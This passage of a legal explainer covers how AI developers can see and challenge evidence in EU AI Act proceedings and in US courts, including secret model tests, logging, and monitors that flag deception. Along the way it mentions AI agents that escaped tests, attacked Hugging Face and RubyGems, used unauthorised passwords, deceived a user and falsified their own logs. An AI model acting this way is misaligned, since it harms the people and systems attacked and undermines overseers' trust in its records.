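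Even if all ten sites are confirmed, the notice that OpenAI proposed might not have covered them, because an agent that posts on a page open to anyone hasn't necessarily got around a security control. OpenAI made a similar argument about the wiki. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court or regulator ruling on the wiki or the ten sites.

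## What a developer may see and challenge in European Union proceedings

EU law lets a developer see evidence and reply to the European Commission's accusations before the Commission fines it. But access to the evidence begins late in the procedure, and much of the material goes only to outside lawyers and experts, who can't show it to the developer's engineers.

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, and the Commission's AI Office exercises those powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules for testing models and for cases that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

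### Requests for information

A case usually starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can ask for the technical documents the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer therefore learns what the Commission wants to know, but not what evidence prompted the request.

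Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for a careless answer even if the model did not misbehave. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, which gives some protection to a developer that answers honestly and later learns more. Anthropic, for example, reported three incidents in July and found a fourth in August.

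If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

### Access to the model and the choice of experts

The Commission's decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. Access can include the source code, the model's weights, the servers it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can match the access that the developer's own employees have. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far less access. The developer's main protection is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the developer could object to handing over weights for a test that needs only the model's answers.

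The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the test. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. These links don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission may still appoint someone who worked for a rival eight months ago.

Under Article 3(5), the developer can send reasoned observations arguing that an appointed expert lacks the required independence or expertise. The Commission may then end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" this. That standard is hard to meet without the expert's contracts or correspondence, which the developer can't demand. Even if the developer meets it, it has no right to a replacement.

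The rules also focus more on an expert's ties to AI companies than on ties to the Commission. The Commission can directly appoint evaluators from its scientific panel, a group of advisers who mostly work in academia. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. A developer could reasonably worry about an evaluator who had already advised the Commission on the incident under investigation. But excluding all panel members would further limit the choice of evaluators, because few people outside the companies that make these models can test them.

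### Tests that the developer may not log

Article 2(3) lets the Commission require the developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

The argument for this power is that a test is much less informative once the developer knows the questions. A developer that could read the Commission's prompts could train the model on them or block those exact requests, and the model would pass without behaving any better elsewhere. Even a log without the prompts could show which account the Commission was using, and the developer could then give that account a more cautious version of the model.

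The argument against turning logging off is that the developer loses its own record of the test. If the Commission's harness dropped a command, as SWE-agent did, or attributed the wrong text to the model, the developer could find the mistake in its own log. Without that log, the Commission, as accuser, may hold the only record, and the regulation doesn't require it to keep a complete log of its tests or to deposit fingerprints of that log with an outside party.

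Another objection, from CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of a technology trade association, is that disabling logs conflicts with developers' duty under Article 55 to protect their most capable models against cyberattacks. If an agent attacked outsiders during a Commission test, as agents did in the AI Security Institute's runs, a developer with its logging off might be unable to stop the attack or explain it afterwards.

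Later access to the Commission's file makes up for only part of the loss. It can give the developer's outside experts the transcripts that the Commission kept, but it cannot show them what the Commission failed to record or provide a second account for comparison. Access may also come months after the test, and the regulation grants it only in cases that may end in a fine. If the Commission instead used the results to request restrictions on the model under Article 93, the developer would have to rely on the general right of access in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

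An encrypted log could meet both concerns. The developer's systems would record the test, but an outsider would hold the key, so nobody at the company could read the prompts. In a dispute, the outsider could compare the log with the Commission's transcripts. Because Article 2(3) applies only as far as necessary, a developer could argue that the Commission has no need to switch off a log that the developer can't read. The Commission might still object that the volume and timing of the entries reveal something about the test.

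### Opening a case and replying to it

The Commission can request information, test a model and request measures before it formally opens a case that may lead to a fine. Even after it opens one, the developer has no access to the evidence until the Commission notifies the developer of its preliminary findings, which set out the accusation.

The Commission can also act before it opens a case. Article 5(3) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears to show an infringement, and the article doesn't mention a hearing.

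A developer can argue that it must get a hearing. Article 94 of the Act extends to these developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers product safety. That article normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before a measure is taken. In urgent cases an authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. On this reading, a developer could lose several weeks of sales before anyone considered its objections, but the authority could not put off hearing them indefinitely.

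After the preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to send written observations and evidence. It can ask for more time before the deadline if it gives reasons. The observations can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes don't count if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A few long agent transcripts could run to thousands of pages, so the developer would have to show why it needs to attach them. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing or for an independent officer to settle procedural disputes, both of which exist in EU competition cases.

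Documents count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them, not the day the developer sends them, and the Commission needn't consider anything it receives late. A file that contains malware counts as not received, though the developer gets a chance to correct the problem. A developer could easily run into this rule in a dispute about hacking, where the evidence may include the malicious package that a model wrote.

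### What the developer's staff and its outside experts can see

The regulation treats the developer's employees and its outside advisers differently:

| Material | The developer's own staff | Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioned in the preliminary findings | Yes, without business secrets and other confidential parts | Normally in full |
| Other documents in the file | Only if the Commission agrees to release a version without confidential parts | Normally in full |
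| Documents whose disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied them | At most a redacted version | Refused or partly redacted, in exceptional cases |
| Internal documents of the Commission, its scientific panel and other authorities | No | No |

The outside advisers must agree to terms set by the Commission, which can make them read some or all of the documents on its premises. They can't share what they learn with anyone who hasn't signed those terms. If an adviser takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, both the adviser and the developer must tell the Commission.

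These rules protect third parties, which may include other developers. If Hugging Face gave the Commission its server logs, OpenAI's lawyers could study them without OpenAI's engineers learning how Hugging Face's security works. If the Commission's file on OpenAI contained Anthropic's test results, OpenAI's staff could not use them to improve a competing product.

But an engineer who knows how the model's harness behaves may be best able to spot a mistake, and that engineer may see only blacked-out pages. The advisers have one week from receiving access to request a version they can show the developer, or to ask for more outside experts to be admitted. The Commission grants such requests only if the access is indispensable to the developer's right to be heard.

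Even outsiders aren't guaranteed full access, because Article 8(11) lets the Commission provide redacted documents instead to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work. The developer can use material from the file only in the case and in related proceedings under the AI Act. OpenAI, for example, could not submit a helpful document from the file in California's lawsuit.

The exclusion of internal documents is probably the most serious limit. Officials need to discuss a case frankly, so there is good reason to withhold a memo in which they debate whether to impose a fine. A record of how they tested a model is different because it is evidence. The regulation has no rule on whether the AI Office's own test transcripts count as internal documents or as evidence. If the Commission relies on the test results, the developer has a strong argument that the transcripts are evidence, but no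 court has yet decided the point.

### The decision and the courts

After considering the observations, the Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case, for instance if it relied on misleading information or if the model's risks change significantly.

The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but every request for information or other investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend it further. A developer that deletes its logs after six months might face an accusation years later with no logs of its own to compare with the Commission's evidence.

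The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, normally within two months. Article 101 also gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it. EU courts generally treat preliminary findings as a preparatory step, so a developer denied a document will usually have to wait for the final decision before it can complain to a court.

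A court can accept such a complaint even if the Commission might have reached the same result anyway. In *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a decision that had blocked UPS's takeover of a rival, TNT. The Commission had relied on the final version of a statistical model without showing it to UPS. UPS did not have to prove that the decision would have been different, only that it might have defended itself better. An AI test's scoring method plays a similar role, so the judgment would help a developer that had to answer a score without seeing how the Commission arrived at it.

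### A disputed score on a secret test

Suppose the Commission suspects that the wholesaler's model uses stray passwords. It appoints an outside expert, who gives the model 400 secret tasks with the developer's logging switched off. Another language model scores the transcripts and marks 60 (15%) as showing unauthorised access. The developer suspects that the scorer counted logins that the tasks had permitted.

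Before the test, the developer can object to the expert and see the Commission's reasons for requesting access, but it can't see the tasks, and it learns nothing during the test. It can't start disputing the score until the Commission notifies it of the preliminary findings. In the table, the 21-day and one-week limits come from the regulation, and the other dates are invented.

| Day | What happens | What the developer can learn |
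|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Commission notifies its findings, and the developer requests the file and names its outside advisers | The accusation and the 15% result |
| 3 | The developer's staff receive the evaluation report with the tasks blacked out | That a language model did the scoring |
| 10 | The Commission sets the terms of disclosure | Who may see the full file and how |
| 12 | The outside expert gets access | The tasks, the transcripts and the scorer's instruction, if they are in the file, but only the expert may read them |
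| 19 | The advisers' week for requesting further access ends | Possibly a few tasks with identifying details removed |
| 21 | Written observations are due | Nothing new |

The outside expert has nine days to check the score. Suppose she reads all 60 transcripts and finds that the task had permitted the login in 42 of them. Excluding those would leave 18 and reduce the rate from 15% to 4.5%. She should also sample the other 340, because a faulty scorer may have missed real misbehaviour there, and the Commission would point that out.

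The developer should request an extension immediately. The regulation doesn't set a deadline for agreeing the terms of disclosure, and it doesn't say that the 21 days start only when the advisers get access. If the Commission took until day 18 to agree the terms, the expert would have almost no time left.

She may also want to rerun the disputed tasks with one sentence changed, to see whether the scorer or the model was at fault. The model is on the developer's servers, and sending the secret tasks there could reveal them to the developer, which the terms forbid. She would need a copy of the model that the developer can't observe, or an arrangement with the Commission to run the tests on its behalf, but the regulation doesn't provide for either.

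If the expert's analysis quotes the secret tasks, the developer's outside lawyers will have to submit that part separately. The company's managers may not be able to read their best argument, and will have to decide from a summary whether to fight the case.

The developer's right to see the raw material depends on whether it is in the Commission's file. If the Commission's expert kept the transcripts on her own computers and gave the Commission only a report, the right of access might not cover them. In that case the developer should list what is missing and explain how each item could change the score. If the Commission fined it anyway, the developer could use that list to make an argument like the one UPS won.

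### What the industry asked for and what changed

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) drew attention to its combination of broad access powers and tightly structured defence rights. CCIA Europe's objections had mixed success:

| CCIA Europe's objection to the draft | What it wanted | Final text |
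|---|---|---|
| Only 14 days to reply | At least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Observations limited to 50 pages | A waiver for complex cases | 50 pages, with no provision for a waiver |
| The Commission can have logging switched off | No such power | The power remains, as far as necessary for integrity and confidentiality |
| No formal way to object to an expert | A right to object on grounds such as neutrality | Reasoned observations, with a high standard for removal |
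| Direct appointment of scientific panel members | An open selection of experts independent of the Commission | Direct appointment remains |
| Access as broad as employees have | Access through the ordinary programming interface first, and the rest as a last resort | Employee-level access remains possible |
| Interim measures without a hearing | No such power, or a hearing and proof of a "direct and immediate" risk | The power remains, without either condition |

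The extra week is probably the most useful change for a developer facing a faulty finding, although 21 days is still short for a technical dispute. The right to comment on experts formally addresses CCIA's complaint, but the Commission decides whether the comments have any effect.

CCIA Europe objected to interim measures on both practical and legal grounds. Its legal argument was that the Act permits such measures against AI systems but not against the general-purpose models they are built on, and that the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself new powers. The objection is serious because the regulation cites two provisions as its basis, one on evaluations and the other on fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But asking for a restriction after an evaluation isn't obviously the same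 as ordering one on a first impression, so a developer that received such an order would have good grounds to challenge it.

CCIA wanted broader access in some respects, but it also complained that access to the file under the draft would expose source code and trade secrets to outsiders. Its position reflects the interests of companies that might be accused in one case and have confidential documents in the file of another. Tighter confidentiality could prevent an accused developer from seeing some of the evidence against it.

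### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request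 for information". Despite that title, Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request under Article 91.

According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public five days later.

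According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Office had written to both companies again the previous Friday, 6 November. This time it asked more specific questions: how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Bloomberg's unnamed sources dated the questions about the breaches to October. Virkkunen's date is probably more reliable for the second request, since she was describing her own institution's action a few days later. KultureGeek adds that the Commission wanted to know how the companies had revised their risk assessments since the incidents.

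Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged in September that OpenAI had not submitted a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems. An accusation of failing to report is easier to prove than one based on a secret test, because the Commission can check whether it received the report. OpenAI could still dispute whether the reporting duty covered that incident.

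By early December the Commission had received the companies' replies but had not announced formal proceedings or preliminary findings, so neither company had a right under the regulation to see the Commission's file. They answered its questions without knowing what Hugging Face or anyone else might have told the investigators.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The companies may not have to dispute the evidence if the Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the summer's attacks happened during tests. When Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, lawyers were already contesting the Commission's power to investigate. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell,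 a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting the agent into service.

The Commission's two public answers don't quite match. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", and said that the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, as with the attack on Hugging Face. Only the first answer would cover a dangerously careless test that nothing escaped from.

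The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. Article 55 helps the Commission because it requires developers of the most capable models to address risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The testing exemption also excludes tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as temporary trials for gathering data outside a laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is structured like product legislation, around the moment a product goes on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

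The Commission's case may be weakest for the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it never intended to release that model, so the Act may not cover it. If the Act does cover it, the Commission could request access to the model's encrypted weights and run the tests that the outside investigators could not. Otherwise, the Commission might have to build its case on the models that OpenAI sells.

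Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would then have to prove less about what each agent intended and more about what the company had foreseen and prepared for. A developer would respond with its risk assessments and test plans, and errors in the agents' logs would matter less.

Whether the Act applies is a question of law, so a developer can raise it without seeing the file. But ignoring a request for information on that basis is risky, because the refusal could itself justify a fine if the courts later sided with the Commission. It is safer to answer the request and state in the reply that the developer doesn't accept the Commission's authority over the test.

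## Machine-produced evidence in court

The EU's rules on access to the file apply only in cases the Commission brings. Suppose the supplier whose table of orders disappeared sues the developer for damages in a US federal court. The supplier's lawyers want to show the jury three exhibits: the raw log of the run, the monitor's finding that the model deceived its user, and an expert witness's study of how often the monitor is wrong.

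Authentication means showing that an exhibit is what the party offering it claims it is. Reliability is whether the method behind the exhibit gives correct results. The judge screens exhibits for both, and the jury decides their weight, which is how much they should count.

| Exhibit | Authentication | Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Did the wholesaler's harness write this file during this run? | Does the harness record runs accurately? | Could missing lines change the story? |
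| Monitor's verdict | Did this monitor give this verdict on this log? | Can it recognise deception in logs of this kind? | Does it add anything to what the jury can read in the log? |
| Error-rate study | Seldom in dispute, because the expert can vouch for her own work | Did she test the monitor soundly, on comparable logs? | How far do her error rates support this verdict? |

### Authenticating the log

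Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the supplier needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine. It can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that produced the record and showing that the system gives an accurate result. The wholesaler's engineer could explain how the harness saves each command and response.

Rule 902(13), in force since 2017, lets a qualified person certify the same facts in writing, so the engineer may not have to testify. The supplier must give the developer notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certification for copies of electronic files, and the person certifying a copy usually compares its digital fingerprint with the original's. A match, like a seal on a log, doesn't show that the original was accurate.

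An engineer could honestly certify a defective log, such as one of the SWE-agent logs with missing commands. The developer should therefore ask which version of the harness wrote the log, what faults the harness's makers know about, and whether a second record exists. Even if the developer finds a gap, a judge will probably admit the log and let the jury decide how much the gap matters. If the supplier offers only excerpts, the developer can use Rule 106 to demand that the jury also see any other passages it should in fairness consider.

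A certificate for the monitor's verdict would prove only that the monitor produced those words. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) points out that, under the official note to Rule 902(13), the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules.

### Why the hearsay rule doesn't keep out a machine's output

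Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof of what it says. Courts generally exclude it because the person who made it isn't there to answer questions under oath. If the wholesaler's analyst testified that a colleague had told her the model lied, the developer could object and insist that the colleague testify.

A developer can't object to hearsay when a witness repeats an automated monitor's output, because Federal Rule of Evidence 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border said he had never crossed it. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a pin at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The appeals court held that the pin wasn't hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, because no person had asserted anything. The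 proper objection would have been that the program was unreliable.

Extending cross-examination to machines wouldn't help much either. According to Furman's report, it is the solution to hearsay, but an AI process can't undergo it. A lawyer can question a language model, unlike a breath tester, but the model takes no oath and faces no penalty for a false answer. Its answers may also depend on the wording and timing of the question, as Mythos 5's did when researchers asked whether it was harming real systems.

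The log also contains statements by people, which the court has to treat separately. An engineer's message that "the supplier allowed this last week" would be hearsay if the developer offered it to prove that the supplier had given permission. The instruction to use any password would usually not be hearsay, because an order doesn't assert a fact. The model's closing message, "Report optimised", would be admissible even if a person had written it, because the supplier wants to prove only what message the model sent its user.

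Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he argues that existing rules handle experts and forgeries well enough, but that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. His proposal would make such testimony inadmissible unless it fitted an exception to the hearsay rule. He considers those exceptions well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad.

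If a model's words counted as statements, the developer would have a simple objection to the analyst's testimony about the monitor. But a party's own statements are admissible against it, so courts would also have to decide whether a confession like the one a user extracted from Claude about Keeper was Anthropic's own admission. The developer's best answer would be that the model has no authority to speak for the company, though that would be harder to argue if the company deploys the model to answer its customers.

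### Rule 702 and the error-rate study

Rule 702 governs expert testimony. Since an amendment in 2023, its text has required the party calling a qualified expert to show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

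The Supreme Court explained how judges should assess scientific methods in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case brought by two families who said a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. Many courts had previously asked only whether specialists generally accepted a method. The Supreme Court kept general acceptance as one factor among several, none of them decisive, and in 1999 it extended judges' duty to screen testimony to all technical experts.

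Suppose the supplier's expert ran the monitor on 300 short customer-service chats. It caught 92% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. But the wholesaler's log came from a coding agent that had worked for several hours.

| *Daubert* factor | How it applies to the study |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method, and have they? | Yes, if the expert hands over the chats, the labels and the monitor's instruction |
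| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Probably not, if she did the study for this case |
| What is the known or potential error rate? | 3% false alarms on short chats, unknown on long coding logs |
| Do standards control how it operates? | Only if she fixed the instruction and threshold before the test |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | They accept testing a monitor on labelled examples, but not necessarily applying the result to a different task |

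The study seems sound as a measurement of the monitor's performance on short chats, but it is weaker evidence of how the monitor performed on the wholesaler's log. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. The developer could ask the judge to exclude the study for that reason, or at least to stop the expert from applying the 3% figure to this log. The supplier could close much of the gap by testing the monitor on comparable coding runs.

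If the judge admits the study, the developer can cross-examine the expert about how she chose the chats and decided which ones were deceptive. This partly makes up for being unable to cross-examine the monitor. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence.

### A verdict that no expert defends

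The supplier might prefer to avoid that questioning by calling only the analyst who ran the monitor and read the result. Rule 702 would apply to an expert who relied on the monitor, but it doesn't clearly apply when a witness without technical expertise reports its output.

The developer could still object under Rules 701 and 403. Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge, although the supplier would reply that the opinion is the monitor's. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The log is already in evidence, so a software verdict of "deceived" may add little except an appearance of scientific authority. But Rule 403 favours admission, and a judge could reasonably decide either way.

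In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. As quoted by Law360, it covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted basic scientific instruments. The log would mostly have fallen outside the rule because a record of commands isn't an expert opinion, though a verdict that the model deceived someone resembles one.

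The committee intended this to be a stricter test than Rule 901(b)(9). According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article on the Texas Law Review's website, the committee wanted to keep the older rule for machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors, but not for AI.

### Objections to Rule 707

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, pointed out that the words literally cover a computer printout (WLF, 2026). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording separates the exhibits well because it covers the verdict, which is a conclusion, but not the login record.

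Critics also feared that the rule would encourage what it was supposed to prevent. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) predicted that it would let in more unreliable testimony, presumably because a rule for offering AI output without an expert could be read as permission to do so. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She seems right about the current federal rules, but the proposed rule might still give the idea to lawyers who had never thought of dispensing with the expert.

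Another dispute concerned the link to Rule 702. Testimony in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that readers shouldn't have to work out how terms written for human experts apply to models and algorithms, and that the committee could write standards for machines directly. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, worried that separate standards would be confusing, because a judge might have to assess the software under one rule and the expert who used it under another. Furman's report also describes disagreement over timing. A few commentators saw no problem that needed solving yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

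The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026:

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of artificial intelligence, using a definition from a 2020 federal law |
| Test | A reference to Rule 702's requirements | The same requirements, written out |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances |
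| Notice to the other side | None | Reasonable notice, so that the other side can respond |
| Exemption | Basic scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof |

Commentators had disagreed about whether to always require an expert. The redraft allows exceptions because convincing validation tests that show a low error rate might establish reliability without an expert.

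The draft note accompanying the redrafted rule would help the developer more than the rule's text. Under the note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, whether outsiders have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party has had access to it. The supplier's monitor would do badly on these factors if its only validation came from short chats and its vendor refused to let the developer run it.

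A monitor that can't explain its verdict would usually fail too, unless an expert could show how developers trained it and that it rarely errs. If the judge admitted the verdict anyway, the developer could, the note suggests, challenge it with earlier, inconsistent outputs. Running the monitor ten times on the same log might produce "deceived" six times and "no deception" four times, which most jurors would understand. The judge could also warn the jury not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

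### What happened in autumn 2026

In its May report, the committee recommended no action on Rule 707. It agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment and chose to consult technology experts first. The questions for its October symposium included whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from Lawyers for Civil Justice.

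The symposium took place in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared split. The law firm's account mentions no vote. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

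The developer therefore cannot invoke Rule 707 yet, although it could cite the draft note as a sensible list of questions. If the committee revived the rule and republished it in August 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest under the judiciary's usual timetable.

The symposium also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence. A party that suspected AI fabrication would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text as well as images and sound, so a developer could use it against a customer who had used a chatbot to invent parts of a log. A mismatch with the developer's own copy of the session might be enough to start the inquiry. Baker Botts notes, though, that only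 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge.

The draft would fit less well if an agent had falsified its own log, as some agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. Generative AI would have fabricated the entry, but the file would be exactly what the harness saved. The file would be authentic evidence of what the agent wrote, though not of what it did.

### Inspecting the source code

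When a machine can't answer questions, the nearest substitute is to examine how it works. *State v. Chun* (2008) concerned the Alcotest 7110, a device that New Jersey police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Twenty defendants challenged it and asked for its source code, the instructions its programmers had written. The first hearings went ahead without the code, but the state's supreme court sent the case back so that the code could be examined. One firm then reviewed it for the defendants and another for the manufacturer, Draeger.

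The defendants' firm ran an automated checking tool that flagged about three in every five lines of code as suspicious. Most such flags don't affect a result, and the court wasn't persuaded that they made the device unreliable. But the inspection also uncovered a real fault that could produce a wrong final reading when a driver gave a third breath sample. Tests of the device as a whole could easily have missed this fault because third samples were unusual. The court required a correction and other safeguards, and held that the device was otherwise reliable enough for its results to be used as evidence.

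*State v. Pickett* (2021) involved TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect contributed to a mixture of several people's DNA. Prosecutors used it against Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder over a shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers requested the source code and the records of how its maker, Cybergenetics, had developed and tested it. The company offered a supervised inspection in which experts could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if they mishandled its secrets. It estimated that reading all 170,000 lines of code would take about eight and a half years.

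An appeals court overturned the trial judge's refusal and ordered access to TrueAllele's source code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the court wrote. To get access, a defendant has to make a specific request and show a particular need, supported by expert evidence. The ruling came before any inspection under the order, so it doesn't show that TrueAllele contained errors.

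In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered New York City's forensic laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program. The defence's expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations without making this clear to the user.

The same approach would work well for the wholesaler's harness, because its code would show whether it discards rejected replies or shortens long outputs. If the monitor is a language model, reading its code would reveal much less, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read as instructions. The developer would learn more by choosing logs and running the monitor on them.

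### What a company can claim in a civil or regulatory case

The defendants in these cases faced criminal convictions. The constitutional right to confront witnesses applies only in criminal prosecutions, and even there courts have mostly declined to treat a machine as a witness. A developer charged with a crime could use the criminal precedents directly. A developer sued by a customer for damages could cite *Chun* and *Pickett* as examples of what inspection can find, but it would need another legal basis for requesting an inspection.

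In a federal civil case, that basis is discovery, the stage at which each side can demand relevant material from the other. If a monitor's vendor isn't a party, the developer can subpoena it. The developer doesn't have to show the particular need required in *Pickett*, and the judge can protect trade secrets with an order like the one in that case. But Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to what is proportionate to the case, so a judge may find access to a vendor's weights too burdensome for what it would prove.

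Rule 26 is most useful against the supplier's expert. She must disclose the "facts or data considered" in forming her opinion, and Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) argues that these can include the prompts and files she gave an AI system and the answers she received. Draft reports have more protection. In the decisions the firm describes, an AI-written draft may keep that protection if the expert took a substantial part in writing it, but may lose it if she simply adopted the AI's conclusions.

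The law isn't settled on whether a party must disclose the prompts its expert gave an AI model. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over the prompts that its expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used to narrow down a set of documents, which the judge regarded as part of Oreskes's method. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), the order was on hold in early December while a district judge reviewed it. If the order stands, a developer will have a strong argument for seeing the prompt that an accuser's expert used to have a model look for deception.

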